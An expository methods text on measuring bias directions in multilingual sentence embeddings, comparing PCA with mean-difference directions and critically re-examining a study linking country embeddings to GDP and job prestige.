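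| PCA of pair differences after subtracting their average | (0, 1) |

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out the extreme case where every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The differences then have no variance, so their first principal component is undefined, even though the shared vector is clearly the right direction.

Centring each pair on its midpoint, as Bolukbasi's group did, avoids this. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing the behaviour of language models, includes this method as Center PCA. Another solution is to reverse the sign of some of the differences, so that their average is close to zero and subtracting it removes little. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by 1 or −1 at random, while *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reverses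 exactly half of them.

Im and Li compared the methods in steering experiments, which add a direction to a language model's internal vectors to change its answers. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and two-option questions about seven behaviours. The mean difference gave the highest accuracy for all seven. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, it reached 90%, compared with 68% for PCA of pair differences, 62% for PCA of all the vectors and 82% for a trained classifier. In their plots for this behaviour, the PCA direction was almost at right angles to the difference between the two kinds of answer.

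They also prove that the mean difference is the best single vector, by squared error, for moving negative examples onto their positive partners. This follows from the fact that an average minimises squared error. It shouldn't settle the choice of direction for a bias scale, because the scale is meant to rank items, not move them. But the experiments show that the direction of greatest variance can miss a contrast that a method using the labels would have found.

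The mean difference can separate two groups even when no real difference exists between them. If 60 vectors of pure noise, with 768 numbers each, are split at random into two groups of 30, the squared distance between the group averages will be about 768 × 2/30 = 51 times the variance of one number. The groups will lie about seven standard deviations apart along the line between their averages, and nearly every vector will fall on its own group's side of the midpoint. The effect is smaller for real embeddings, which vary mostly in fewer directions, but the researcher still has to test the direction on jobs that were not used to compute it. The same applies to max-margin directions and others that a classifier learns from labels.

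PCA does not use the labels, so if its first component separates surgeons from janitors, that is evidence that the difference between them is large in the embeddings. PCA is therefore better for finding the main distinctions in an encoder's embeddings, and it is the only one of the three methods that works for countries when the researcher has not chosen a contrast in advance. The difference of group means is usually better for measuring a property the researcher has already chosen. Pair differences suit properties like gender, because two words can differ in gender and little else. Using graded ratings, such as a prestige score of 5.2 for electricians, would require a regression instead of any of these methods.

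### Two odd word pairs

PCA can also fail on carefully chosen pairs. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, used the smaller version of BERT to compute a gender direction for each of 25 pairs, such as man–woman, and compared these directions with the first principal component. The directions had little in common overall. The component mostly followed two pairs that differed a lot from the other 23. Without those two pairs, the new component represented the rest better.

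This may be because the distances are squared. A pair whose vectors are three times as far apart as a typical pair's has nine times the weight, so two such pairs could almost match the other 23 combined.

Schröder and colleagues also construct a case in which the first component is completely wrong. For example, the female words could lie at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male partners at (1, −2) and (1, 2). Both female words are to the left of their partners, so the gender direction is horizontal. But the vertical variance is 4 and the horizontal variance is 1, so the first component is vertical and explains 80% of the variance. A word at (0, 5), which is equally similar to the two groups, would get the highest possible bias score, and a word at (5, 0) would get zero. The average difference between the female and male words, (−2, 0), gives the right direction.

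They recommend computing each pair's direction separately and checking how strongly these directions correlate with one another and with the component. If all the correlations are weak, one direction may not be enough. Jobs and countries have no pairs, but the researcher can check each item's share of the variance along the direction, as with the outlier above, or leave out one item at a time and measure how much the direction changes.

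### Fixing the sign

A component's sign can be positive or negative, depending on details of the software and the data. In the 2019 paper by Schramowski and colleagues, good actions had negative scores, such as −7.9 for "welcome" and −7.4 for "smile", but in the later version they have positive scores. The sign can flip like this even if the encoder's moral associations stay the same.

Libovický computed a separate direction for each of 13 languages, and the signs vary between languages. For the country-of-origin prompts in Distilled mUSE, Germanic-speaking countries lie at the negative end in German and English and at the positive end in Czech and Hungarian. Across the 13 languages, Western or Germanic-speaking countries are at the negative end in eight and at the positive end in five. Yet all 13 correlations with GDP are positive in his tables, so he must have reported absolute values or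 flipped the signs first. Averaging the correlations with their original signs would have given about −0.17 instead of 0.71.

Taking absolute values solves this problem, but it makes correlations that are really zero look positive (by about 0.12 on average for 42 countries) and hides real reversals. If richer countries lay near the prestigious jobs in one language and near the low-prestige jobs in another, the absolute values would not show the difference.

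The researcher can fix the sign more safely with items whose order is not in doubt. *EasySteer* compares the average scores of the positive and negative examples and flips the direction if the positive average is lower. For the job scale, the researcher could choose surgeon and lawyer as high anchors and janitor and ditch digger as low anchors before looking at any results, and apply the same rule in every language. When later projecting countries onto the job scale, the researcher should still use the jobs to set the sign, because using GDP would assume the answer.

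Another option is to correlate each language's job scores with the English ones and flip those that correlate negatively. This works when the correlations are strong, but when they are close to zero, flipping makes noise look like agreement because every correlation ends up positive.

### The eigenvalue gap and resampling

Changing the items can turn the dominant direction further when the gap between the first and second eigenvalues is small. If the two eigenvalues are equal, the vectors vary equally in every direction within a plane, and the one PCA returns is arbitrary.

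Suppose using a few different items added a covariance of 0.5 between the first two components without changing their variances. The first component would then turn by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.5 / gap. This angle is 3 degrees for the gap of 8.5 in the first example, but 32 degrees for a gap of 0.5.

Schramowski and colleagues require the first eigenvalue to be "significantly larger than the rest", but give no test or threshold for this. If the data are close to normal, an eigenvalue λ estimated from n items has a standard error of roughly λ√(2/n). For the Universal Sentence Encoder and 64 verbs, this gives an error of 2.1 percentage points on the first component's 12.11%. The second component is 4.25 points lower, about twice the error, so the two are less clearly equal than the paper's conclusion about "multiple" directions suggests, though the gap is not wide.

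The gap between the first and second components doesn't show what a direction means. In the three sets of random verbs, the gap was 5.9, 7.6 and 4.3 points. The set with the smallest gap was the one with no correlation to moral judgments, but three sets are too few to establish a pattern.

Resampling the items measures stability more directly. For Libovický's jobs, it would work like this:

1. Draw 30 high-prestige and 30 low-prestige jobs at random from the two lists, with replacement, so that some jobs appear more than once and others not at all.
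2. Centre the drawn vectors, compute the first component and fix its sign with the anchor jobs.
3. Record its cosine with the original direction, and the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to all 60 jobs.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and look at the spread of both numbers.

Each draw leaves out a little over a third of the jobs, so a direction that depends on one or two of them will change a lot from draw to draw. In the example with the outlier, a draw of five jobs would miss the outlier a third of the time, and the cosines would tend to fall into two clusters. The results may also vary widely because the first two eigenvalues are close together. In that case the two components may switch order from draw to draw, and it makes more sense to study the plane they span than either direction alone.

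As a stricter check, Schramowski and colleagues repeated the PCA with a second set of good and bad verbs that had no overlap with the first. The first components from the two sets correlated at 0.92. Together with the results from the random sets, this shows that the exact verbs hardly matter as long as the list contrasts good actions with bad ones. Both lists could still share some other contrast, such as pleasant against unpleasant words.

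Computing the direction separately in each language also tests its stability. In the study by Libovický, the first component separated high- from low-prestige jobs well in most languages. But in multilingual MPNet and Distilled mUSE, the scores of the same jobs correlated relatively weakly across languages, which is possible because two directions can both separate the groups and still order the jobs within each group differently. The weak correlation is surprising for MPNet, which was trained on paired translations. In every encoder except XLM-R-NLI, the scores tended to agree more between languages with similar vocabulary, which suggests that they partly depend on the words in the job titles.

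## Naming the direction with labels and human judgement

The fourth step is to name the direction. The researcher correlates the countries' projection scores with properties that were not in the prompts, such as lying on the Baltic Sea or belonging to NATO, and ranks the properties by correlation. A person then judges what the properties at the two ends of the ranking have in common.

Libovický used 43 yes-or-no labels for the countries. Eighteen are geographical (Alps, Black Sea, island), 10 are linguistic (Slavic languages, Cyrillic alphabet) and 15 are political (NATO, monarchy, former Yugoslavia). The labels describe the world before 2021, when he estimates the encoders' training data ends, so Finland counts as neutral and Croatia as not using the euro. He also correlated the scores with GDP per person in 2019, adjusted for prices.

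### Correlating a yes-or-no label with the scores

A label L is 1 for countries that have a property and 0 for the others. Its Pearson correlation with the scores is the covariance of L and the scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Let p be the share of countries with L = 1, and let q = 1 − p. M₁ and M₀ are the average scores of the countries with L = 1 and L = 0, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores.

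1. The average of L is p. Its variance is p − p² = pq, because L² = L.
2. The average of L times the score is pM₁, since countries without the label contribute zero.
3. The average score is pM₁ + qM₀, so the covariance is pM₁ − p(pM₁ + qM₀) = pq(M₁ − M₀).
4. Dividing by √(pq) and by s gives r = √(pq) × (M₁ − M₀) / s.

Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation. Suppose six items have the scores 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2, and the first three have the label. The group averages are 1.33 and −1.33, s is √(12/6) = 1.41, and √(pq) is 0.5. So r = 0.5 × 2.67 / 1.41 = 0.94. r is below 1 because the scores also differ within each group.

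The factor √(pq) makes r depend on how many items have the label. If only the first item had it, r would be 0.63, even though that item has the highest score. If the scores of 42 countries were evenly spaced and the three Benelux countries took the top three places, the Benelux label would have a correlation of only 0.45, while a label for the top 21 countries would reach 0.87. Ranking labels by correlation therefore favours those that cover about half of the countries, and may miss a small group at the very end of the scale. The gap (M₁ − M₀) / s does not have this problem (it is 1.73 for both country labels), so it's worth listing next to r.

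### The results for European countries

The table shows what Libovický found for the two sets of country prompts, origin and prestige, across the 13 languages.

| Encoder | Origin: average correlation with GDP | Origin: languages judged east-west | Prestige: average correlation with GDP | Prestige: languages judged east-west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MPNet | 0.79 | 13 of 13 | 0.79 | 13 of 13 |
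| Distilled mUSE | 0.71 | 13 of 13 | 0.71 | 13 of 13 |
| LaBSE | 0.48 | 13 of 13 | 0.50 | 13 of 13 |
| XLM-R-NLI | 0.47 | 11 of 13 | 0.50 | 11 of 13 |

The east-west results of 1.00 and .85 are shares of languages, although the paper prints them next to correlations with GDP. For each language, a person judged whether the strongest labels at the two ends matched the political and economic divide between Eastern and Western Europe. A value of 1.00 means that the pair was judged to match in all 13 languages. Even in MPNet, which has the clearest results, the labels themselves fit imperfectly, and the correlation for "Western Europe" is between 0.62 and 0.72 wherever it is the strongest label at its end.

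Asking about prestige makes almost no difference. Libovický calls the direction "presumed country prestige" in the conclusion, but the study has no data on how people regard each country. The name is based on the direction's link with GDP and its interpretation as an east-west divide. A survey of countries' reputations would test more directly whether the name fits.

The correlations behind the averages vary somewhat between languages. For the origin prompts in MPNet, the correlation with GDP is 0.80 or 0.81 in 12 languages and 0.62 in Russian. In LaBSE it ranges from 0.41 to 0.56.

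The average correlation of 0.47 for XLM-R-NLI is too high because it covers only ten languages and leaves out Czech, French and Italian. The table has a dash for these three, which presumably means that their correlations were not significant, since no printed correlation is below 0.31. The average would be 0.36 if the missing values were zero and at most 0.43 if they were just below the significance cut-off. The averages for job prestige count dashes as zero, so they are not comparable with the averages here.

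### Deciding what the labels have in common

For English in MPNet, the strongest labels were Slavic languages at one end (−0.69) and Western Europe at the other (0.71). Calling this an east-west direction seems reasonable. Other pairs that passed are less clearly east-west. In LaBSE, Northern Europe was the strongest label at one end in six of the 13 languages with the origin prompts, and for Russian the label at the other end was South-East Europe, so one could just as well call that direction north-south.

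The judgements are also inconsistent. In Portuguese, XLM-R-NLI produced the same pair of labels for the origin and prestige prompts, with Balkan countries at one end and neutral countries at the other. The pair counted as east-west only for the origin prompts, although the correlation with GDP was higher for the prestige prompts (0.51 against 0.34). "Atlantic" against "post-communist" counted as east-west in Finnish, but "coastal" against "post-communist" did not in French.

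The direction may also reflect language families. Four encoders, 13 languages and two sets of country prompts give 104 pairs of labels. In 76 of these pairs, at least one label is linguistic, usually Slavic or Germanic languages. The label "Eastern Europe" is never the strongest at its end of the direction.

This doesn't refute the east-west reading, because the labels overlap so much. Of the 42 countries, 21 used to be communist, including all 13 with a Slavic majority language, so the two labels correlate at 0.67. Only the eight countries that were communist but are not Slavic can separate them: Hungary, Romania, Moldova, Albania, Kosovo, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. If these lie next to Poland and Bulgaria, the direction follows the old blocs. If they lie between the Slavic countries and the rest, language probably plays a part too.

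Libovický explains that he judged the pairs by hand because any fixed list of Eastern and Western countries would be ambiguous. That is a fair reason, but anyone judging the pairs still has to decide which countries count as Eastern or Western. The paper does not report how many people judged the pairs, how well they agreed, or whether they could see the country scores and the correlations with GDP. The judges also answered a yes-or-no question about only one interpretation, which makes it easy to find what one expects.

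A blind version would be cheap:

1. Write down several possible readings in advance, such as east-west, north-south, language family, size and no clear pattern, with a rule for borderline cases.
2. Put each pair of labels on a card that doesn't show the encoder, the language, the prompts or the correlation with GDP.
3. Add decoy cards, made from the second and third components and from randomly shuffled scores.
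4. Have three people who have not seen the results sort the cards independently.
5. Report how well they agreed, and how many decoys they sorted as east-west.

The decoys matter because many of the 43 labels apply only to western countries or only to eastern ones, so even shuffled scores will sometimes produce a pair that looks like east and west.

Raw agreement between the judges would be misleading. Suppose two people judge 100 cards. They both accept 80 as east-west, both reject 5, and disagree on 15. The first accepts 90 in total and the second accepts 85. They agree on 85% of the cards, but two people who accepted cards at random at these rates would agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved: (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32, which is poor.

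### How large a correlation has to be

The paper gives the number of countries as 40 but lists 42. For a single correlation to be significant at the 5% level, its absolute value has to exceed 0.31 with 40 countries or 0.30 with 42. These thresholds come from t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²), which has to exceed 2.02 in absolute value.

That threshold is right for GDP, a single property, but too low for the best of 43 labels. If the scores were pure noise, about two labels would still pass. If the labels were also independent, the strongest would pass 89% of the time and reach 0.38 or more half of the time. Someone who looks only at the top of the ranking would therefore nearly always find a label that passes, even if the scores were noise.

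The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of labels, which gives 0.12% for each label and raises the threshold to about 0.50. For the origin prompts, the stronger of the two labels exceeds this threshold in every language in MPNet, Distilled mUSE and LaBSE. In XLM-R-NLI, neither label exceeds it in Czech (0.40), Greek (0.42), French (0.49) or Italian (0.49), yet Greek and Italian are among the 11 languages judged east-west.

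Bonferroni is strict, especially when labels overlap as much as "Slavic languages" and "Cyrillic alphabet". The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by 43, and accepts all the labels up to that point. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted labels, rather than the chance of making any. If ten labels pass, the weakest can have a correlation as low as about 0.40.

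The researcher can also shuffle the scores among the countries several thousand times and record the strongest label correlation each time. The strongest correlation in the unshuffled data should exceed 95% of these values. Shuffling leaves the overlaps between labels intact, so the test is not needlessly strict, but it wrongly treats the countries as interchangeable.

### Neighbouring countries resemble each other

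All these thresholds assume each country is an independent observation. But Denmark and Sweden are similar in income, language, religion and climate, so adding one to a sample that includes the other provides little new information. *Neighbours and relatives*, a paper on cultural evolution, gives the example of a significant correlation between countries' Nobel prizes and their IKEA stores. Both are concentrated in northern Europe, and nobody thinks one causes the other.

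Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated pairs of causally unrelated variables for 236 nations. When location explained 80% of the variation in both variables, an ordinary regression found a significant relationship in 77% of the datasets, instead of the expected 5%. When shared cultural ancestry explained 80%, the figure was 36%. In real data, they found strong evidence that GDP per person clusters by both location and cultural ancestry. They also reanalysed 12 published cross-national correlations, and half were compatible with zero once they controlled for distance and related languages.

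The false positive rates would differ for 42 countries on one continent, but the problem is the same. PCA makes it worse because it can turn resemblance between neighbours into a scale. For example, four countries in a row from west to east could have vectors with one entry for each of the three borders between them. Each entry is 0 for countries on one side of its border and 1 for those on the other, perhaps because texts about the two sides mention different rivers.

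| Country | Vector | Score on the first component | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | 0.85 | 40,000 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 0.35 | 30,000 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | −0.35 | 20,000 |
| D | (1, 1, 1) | −0.85 | 10,000 |

The first component explains 68% of the variance and puts the countries in geographical order. Its correlation with GDP is above 0.99, although nothing in the vectors has to do with money. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) describe a similar effect in genetics in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*. When neighbouring populations are genetically similar, maps of the principal components show wave-like patterns that can be mistaken for traces of particular migrations.

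Income in Europe falls roughly from north-west to south-east. An encoder could therefore produce a direction that correlates with GDP just by placing neighbouring countries near each other because texts mention them together.

The list includes nearly every country in Europe rather than a sample, so significance doesn't matter for the descriptive claim that the scores line up with GDP among these countries. But the paper concludes that economic power is the most prominent feature of the countries in the embeddings, which requires ruling out other features that follow the same geographic pattern.

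The strongest correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. A correlation of 0.79 would be significant with only seven independent countries, while 0.48 would need 18. It is hard to say whether Europe's countries amount to 18 independent observations, so the results for LaBSE and XLM-R-NLI are much less certain than those for MPNet.

Common remedies still left many false positives in simulations by Claessens and colleagues. Adding latitude or longitude to the regression left the false positive rate above 50% when the variables clustered strongly by location. Comparing countries only within the same continent lowered it to 35%, but this doesn't help when all the countries are in Europe. Their preferred method models how similar two countries should be, based on the distance between them and how closely their languages are related. It reduced false positives to 23% under strong spatial clustering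 and removed the excess due to cultural ancestry, while still detecting most real effects.

### Separating GDP from the east-west divide

Even a real correlation with GDP might only reflect the political divide, since western countries are richer on average. Claessens and colleagues mention post-communist status as one of the variables that a comparison of countries may need to control for. A partial correlation does this. It is the correlation between the scores and GDP that remains after removing whatever the east-west label can predict about either of them:

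r(score, GDP | west) = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the scores and GDP, r₂ between the scores and the label, and r₃ between GDP and the label. With English origin prompts in MPNet, Libovický reports r₁ = 0.80 and, for the label "Western Europe", r₂ = 0.71. He doesn't report r₃, so the table uses three plausible values.

| Correlation between GDP and "Western Europe" | GDP, controlling for the label | The label, controlling for GDP |
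|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

GDP's correlation remains substantial in all three cases, while that of the east-west label falls more. This gives some support for the name "rich and poor" over "east and west", but the comparison favours GDP because a yes-or-no label can't capture differences within each half of Europe. A fairer comparison would use a graded measure of east and west, such as longitude or distance from Brussels.

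The result can differ in the weaker encoders. For Portuguese in LaBSE, the direction correlates at 0.51 with GDP and at −0.60 with the label for Slavic languages. If GDP and the Slavic label correlate at −0.5, controlling for the label reduces the correlation with GDP to 0.30, which is no longer significant.

A simpler check is to correlate the scores with GDP separately within the 21 formerly communist countries and the 21 others. If the correlation disappears within both groups, the direction mostly represents the divide between them. But with only 21 countries in each group, a correlation has to reach 0.43 to be significant.

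It also helps to check countries whose expected positions differ between the two names. Slovenia and the Czech Republic were communist, but had a higher GDP per person in 2019 than Greece and Portugal. They should lie closer to the rich end than Greece and Portugal if the direction represents wealth, but on the opposite side from them if it represents political blocs. Luxembourg's GDP per person is so high that it can shift a Pearson correlation by itself. Using the logarithm of GDP or a rank correlation reduces its influence.

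Another candidate label is how often texts mention a country. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) found that language models are more likely to break rare country names into pieces, and that the vectors of these countries are less distinct from one another. Several of Europe's poorest countries, such as Moldova and Kosovo, probably appear in far fewer texts than Germany or France. Adding each name's frequency and number of pieces to the list of properties would test this label. Luxembourg and Iceland, which are rich but rarely mentioned, and Russia and Ukraine, which are poorer but often in the news, would help separate frequency from wealth.

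### Names from crowds

Researchers who use algorithms to look for biases have the same problem of interpretation. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm to sort first names from American birth records into 12 groups by the similarity of their vectors, and 30,000 common words into 64 categories, such as food or jobs. For each group of names, the algorithm then picked the three words in a category that were most closely associated with that group. It used no data on gender or ethnicity, but the groups of names differed in both.

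To test whether the associations were stronger than chance, Swinger and colleagues randomly rotated one set of vectors 10,000 times and selected the best words again after each rotation. A rotation preserves the relationships among the names and among the words but breaks the alignment between the two. Repeating the selection accounts for the algorithm's search for strong associations. After applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, they found 160 to 442 significant associations, depending on the embedding.

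The researchers showed workers in the United States several sets of three words and asked them to match each set to a group of names. For "registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman", workers chose from eight groups, and the most common choice was the group with Janice, Jeanette and Mattie, which was also the algorithm's choice. The researchers decided against asking people directly whether each association was a stereotype because people can find a reason for almost any association once someone suggests it.

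Across the 12 strongest tests for each embedding, the workers' most common choice matched the algorithm's 65% of the time. Tests had about eight options on average, so guessing would match about 12% of the time. Agreement was 72% for an embedding trained on Google News, and 80% and 48% for two trained on web pages. At least 18 workers did each test. To qualify, workers had to pass an exam on which names belong together, and only 37% passed. They earned a bonus for giving the same answers as most other workers.

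This design is better than a yes-or-no judgement because people can get the answer wrong. But it measures something narrower than whether an association exists, since an embedding may contain associations that American crowd workers don't know about. The most common answer can also match the algorithm's even if most workers chose other answers.

A matching task would also work for countries. The researcher could show people the five highest and five lowest countries on each of the first four components and ask them to match each component to one of four names, such as "rich and poor", "north and south", "large and small" and "coastal and landlocked". If people can't tell which component "rich and poor" describes, the name is not specific enough.

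### Names from language models

Researchers can also use a language model to help name a direction. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied which posts get the most approval on Reddit. They encoded posts with a small Sentence-BERT model and kept the first ten principal components, which together explained about 56% of the variance. For each component, they read the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring posts and also gave them to GPT-5.

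Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the three most plausible interpretations in order, each with a name of at most five words, a short explanation and a quotation from either end. The first component was named "Narrow help-requests vs. broad engagement prompts". The tenth was named "Serendipitous 'found this' shares", which describes only one end of the scale. The researchers write that GPT-5's interpretations matched their own, but they give no measure of agreement.

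The method is quick, and the quotations let readers check a name against the posts. But the prompt told GPT-5 that the posts came from the two ends of a component and required three interpretations, without the option of reporting no clear pattern, so the model would have proposed three names even for random posts. The 60 posts are also a tiny fraction of the roughly 813,000 in the main analysis, and a name that fits the extremes may not describe the differences between ordinary posts.

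A further risk with European countries is that a language model, like a human annotator, has learned the division between east and west and may suggest it as the name for any list that fits even loosely. Removing the country names would not help, because the lists contain no other information. Testing the model on lists made from shuffled scores would show how often it suggests east and west when the scores contain no real pattern.

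A researcher can test any proposed name by checking how well it predicts scores that weren't used to choose it. For example, a person or model could see the scores of 21 countries and name the direction. Someone else, who knows only the name, would then rank the other 21 countries, and the rank correlation between this ranking and the real scores would measure how well the name fits. "Rich and poor", "east and west" and "Slavic and Germanic" could all be tested this way. The scores of Slovenia, Greece, Hungary and Iceland would be most useful for choosing between them, because the expected positions of these countries depend on which name is used.

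## Projecting groups onto a scale learned elsewhere

In the last step of the test, the projection probe, the researcher scores one kind of prompt on a direction computed from another kind. Libovický computed a direction from sentences about jobs and then scored sentences about countries on it. If Norway and Switzerland scored close to surgeons, and Moldova and Albania close to janitors, the encoder would link people's country of origin with the status of their jobs.

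### Scoring two countries on the job scale

The four invented jobs in the earlier hand calculation had an average of (0, 0) and a dominant direction of (0.857, 0.514), with the surgeon and the judge at the positive end. Two invented countries, A and B, have item vectors (1, −1) and (0, 2).

- Country A scores 0.857 × 1 + 0.514 × (−1) = 0.34.
- Country B scores 0.857 × 0 + 0.514 × 2 = 1.03.

Country B therefore lies closer to the prestigious jobs. The countries had no influence on the direction, which depends only on the jobs.

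These scores use the average of the jobs as the centre. The researcher could instead subtract the average of the two countries, (0.5, 0.5), which would change the scores to −0.34 and 0.34. For any centre c, the score is m·(x − c) = m·x − m·c, and the last term is the same for every country (0.69 when c is the average of the jobs). Changing the centre therefore shifts all the scores equally, which can change their signs but not their order, the gaps between them or their correlation with GDP.

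The sign of a single country's score means little, because the country templates contain "Being from" where the job templates have "Working as", and this difference may move all the countries towards one end of the job scale. The two scores support the claim that country B ranks above country A, but not that both have high prestige.

Correlations also don't measure the size of an effect. The two countries are 0.69 apart, while the jobs range from −3.60 to 3.09, so the gap between the countries is about a tenth of the range of the jobs. If all the gaps between countries were a thousand times smaller, the correlation between country scores and GDP would be the same. Reporting the spread of the country scores as a share of the spread of the job scores would help, but Libovický's tables contain only correlations.

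### Countries on the job-prestige direction

Libovický first checked whether the job direction separates the 30 high-prestige jobs from the 30 low-prestige ones. The table shows how well it separated them and the results of projecting the country-prestige prompts onto that direction. In the fourth column, missing correlations count as zero, as they do in his averages. In the fifth, they are all assumed to be just below the significance cut-off of 0.30.

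| Encoder | Accuracy for jobs | Languages with a printed GDP correlation | Average GDP correlation | Highest possible average | Languages judged east-west |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MPNet | 93% | 3 of 13 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 1 of 13 |
| Distilled mUSE | 85% | 10 of 13 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 9 of 13 |
| LaBSE | 88% | 3 of 13 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 3 of 13 |
| XLM-R-NLI | 91% | 2 of 13 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1 of 13 |

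The accuracies are high for a method that never sees the labels. If the scores were random, picking the better of the two signs would give about 55%. But 85% means nine of the 60 jobs are on the wrong side, so his description of the separation as almost perfect is too generous for Distilled mUSE. It misplaced 13 jobs in Finnish, while XLM-R-NLI misplaced only one in Spanish. The paper doesn't explain where the cutoff between high and low scores lies, and choosing it to fit the labels would inflate the accuracies somewhat.

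Libovický concludes that three of the encoders do not connect job prestige with country of origin and that Distilled mUSE does, which he considers a possible source of discrimination. The encoders do differ, since ten languages have a printed correlation in Distilled mUSE and at most three do in each of the others. But the difference is smaller than the averages suggest, because a correlation that isn't printed could be 0.25 as easily as zero.

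The tables also don't show which end of the direction has the prestigious jobs. For Distilled mUSE in English, former Yugoslavia is the strongest label at the negative end and the 15 older EU members are the strongest at the positive end. In Romanian, these are reversed. The printed GDP correlations can't show whether richer countries lie nearer to jobs like surgeon or jobs like janitor, because they are positive whichever way the direction points.

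### Is the order of the countries random?

For the other three encoders, Libovický calls the order of the countries random in most cases. He bases this on two findings: the scores mostly don't correlate with GDP, and the strongest labels don't fit an east-west divide. But a systematic order, such as alphabetical order, could also fail both checks.

His own tables for MPNet suggest that the order is systematic. "Northern Europe" is the strongest label at one end in 11 of the 13 languages, "German-speaking" is the strongest at the other end in 10, and both are true in 9. The correlations for "German-speaking" range from 0.45 to 0.53. With 43 labels to choose from, one such correlation could be due to chance, but if the order were random in each language, the same two labels would not keep coming out strongest.

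LaBSE shows a similar but weaker pattern, with former Yugoslavia at one end in eight languages and a correlation of 0.71 in Russian. In XLM-R-NLI, the labels change from language to language, and no label appears in Czech or Romanian, so "random" describes this encoder better.

MPNet and LaBSE learned from paired translations, so their results in 13 languages are partly copies of one measurement. Finding the same order across languages shows that it is a stable property of the encoder, but not that it means anything important. An order running from northern to German-speaking countries doesn't look like a familiar stereotype about work, and it may come from some feature of the country names. The results support the narrower claim that the job direction has no consistent link with wealth or the east-west divide in these encoders.

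Correlating the country scores from each pair of languages would directly test whether the order is random. Correlations near zero would mean that the order is mostly noise, and high ones would mean that the direction orders countries by something the labels don't capture.

### Differences between languages

For each pair of languages, Libovický correlated the scores of the 60 jobs. He then tested whether the strength of the correlation depends on the distance between the countries where people speak the two languages, the difference in those countries' GDP, or the similarity of the two vocabularies.

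| Encoder | Distance | Difference in GDP | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MPNet | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Distilled mUSE | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| LaBSE | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| XLM-R-NLI | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Agreement should fall as distance grows, which would make the figures negative. They are all positive, so he presumably dropped the signs here as well. Vocabulary matters most in three encoders, probably because the words in the job titles affect the scores. For example, the French and Italian words for lawyer, *avocat* and *avvocato*, look alike, while the Finnish *asianajaja* looks like neither. The agreement between languages is therefore weak evidence that their speakers share opinions about jobs. In XLM-R-NLI the languages hardly differ, so there is little variation for any of these factors to explain.

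The 13 languages form 78 pairs. A correlation of 0.22 would be significant if the pairs were independent, but each language belongs to 12 pairs, so one unusual language can affect all 12. Shuffling the names of the languages in one of the two tables and recomputing the correlation many times would give a fairer significance threshold. The translations could also cause differences, because Libovický used one family of translation systems for German and Russian and another for the remaining ten languages.

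### What one distilled encoder can show

As Libovický writes, the result for Distilled mUSE agrees with earlier findings that distilled models are more biased. But it adds almost no support for those findings, because only one encoder shows the effect, and besides being distilled, that encoder is the smallest of the four, has a different underlying network and separates the jobs least accurately.

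Multilingual MPNet is also distilled. SBERT's *Multilingual Models*, a documentation page for the Sentence-BERT software, calls the procedure multilingual knowledge distillation. Its purpose is to extend an encoder to new languages, whereas the distillation of mUSE produced a smaller model. Perhaps only distillation that shrinks a model increases bias. Testing this would require running the same prompts through the original Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder, which Libovický did not include, and preferably through several pairs of large and small models. If the original has the same correlation with GDP, the small model inherited it.

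The effect could also arise by chance. Scores along a random direction mix all the components of the country vectors, and the first component contributes most because it is the largest. In this encoder, that component correlates with GDP at 0.71. If it explains 40% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over the others, roughly one random direction in five would give scores that correlate with GDP at 0.53 or more, which is the average of the ten printed correlations. If it explains only 20%, about one in 20 would. The paper doesn't report the explained variance, so readers cannot tell how surprising the result is.

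Agreement between ten languages doesn't rule this out if the languages share much of their geometry. A better baseline would be to fit directions on unrelated prompts, such as prompts about kitchen utensils, and measure how strongly country scores on those directions correlate with GDP.

Such a test would be worth running on small encoders because labour-market software uses them. *Unified Work Embeddings* (De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte, 2025) presents a 109-million-parameter encoder, designed for fast use in production, that ranks job titles and skills by how close their embeddings are. If such an encoder linked nationality with job prestige, mentioning a country in a text could change which jobs it ranks first.

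No one seems to have published a repeat of Libovický's test on encoders from 2025 or 2026. Two related studies appeared in 2026. Sudevan, Pal and colleagues, in *Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models*, report that embeddings link particular currencies to risk or poverty, much like the link between countries and wealth. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* compares police-style search queries with descriptions of crimes that differ only in the race they mention. The racial terms changed the cosine similarities and search rankings in all six encoders tested, by varying amounts.

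Results from four older encoders therefore may not hold for current ones. The encoders tested in *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) agreed on some jobs, such as nurse (female) and CEO (male), but for other jobs the size and even the direction of the gender association depended on the encoder and the words in the prompt.

### Association tests are projections too

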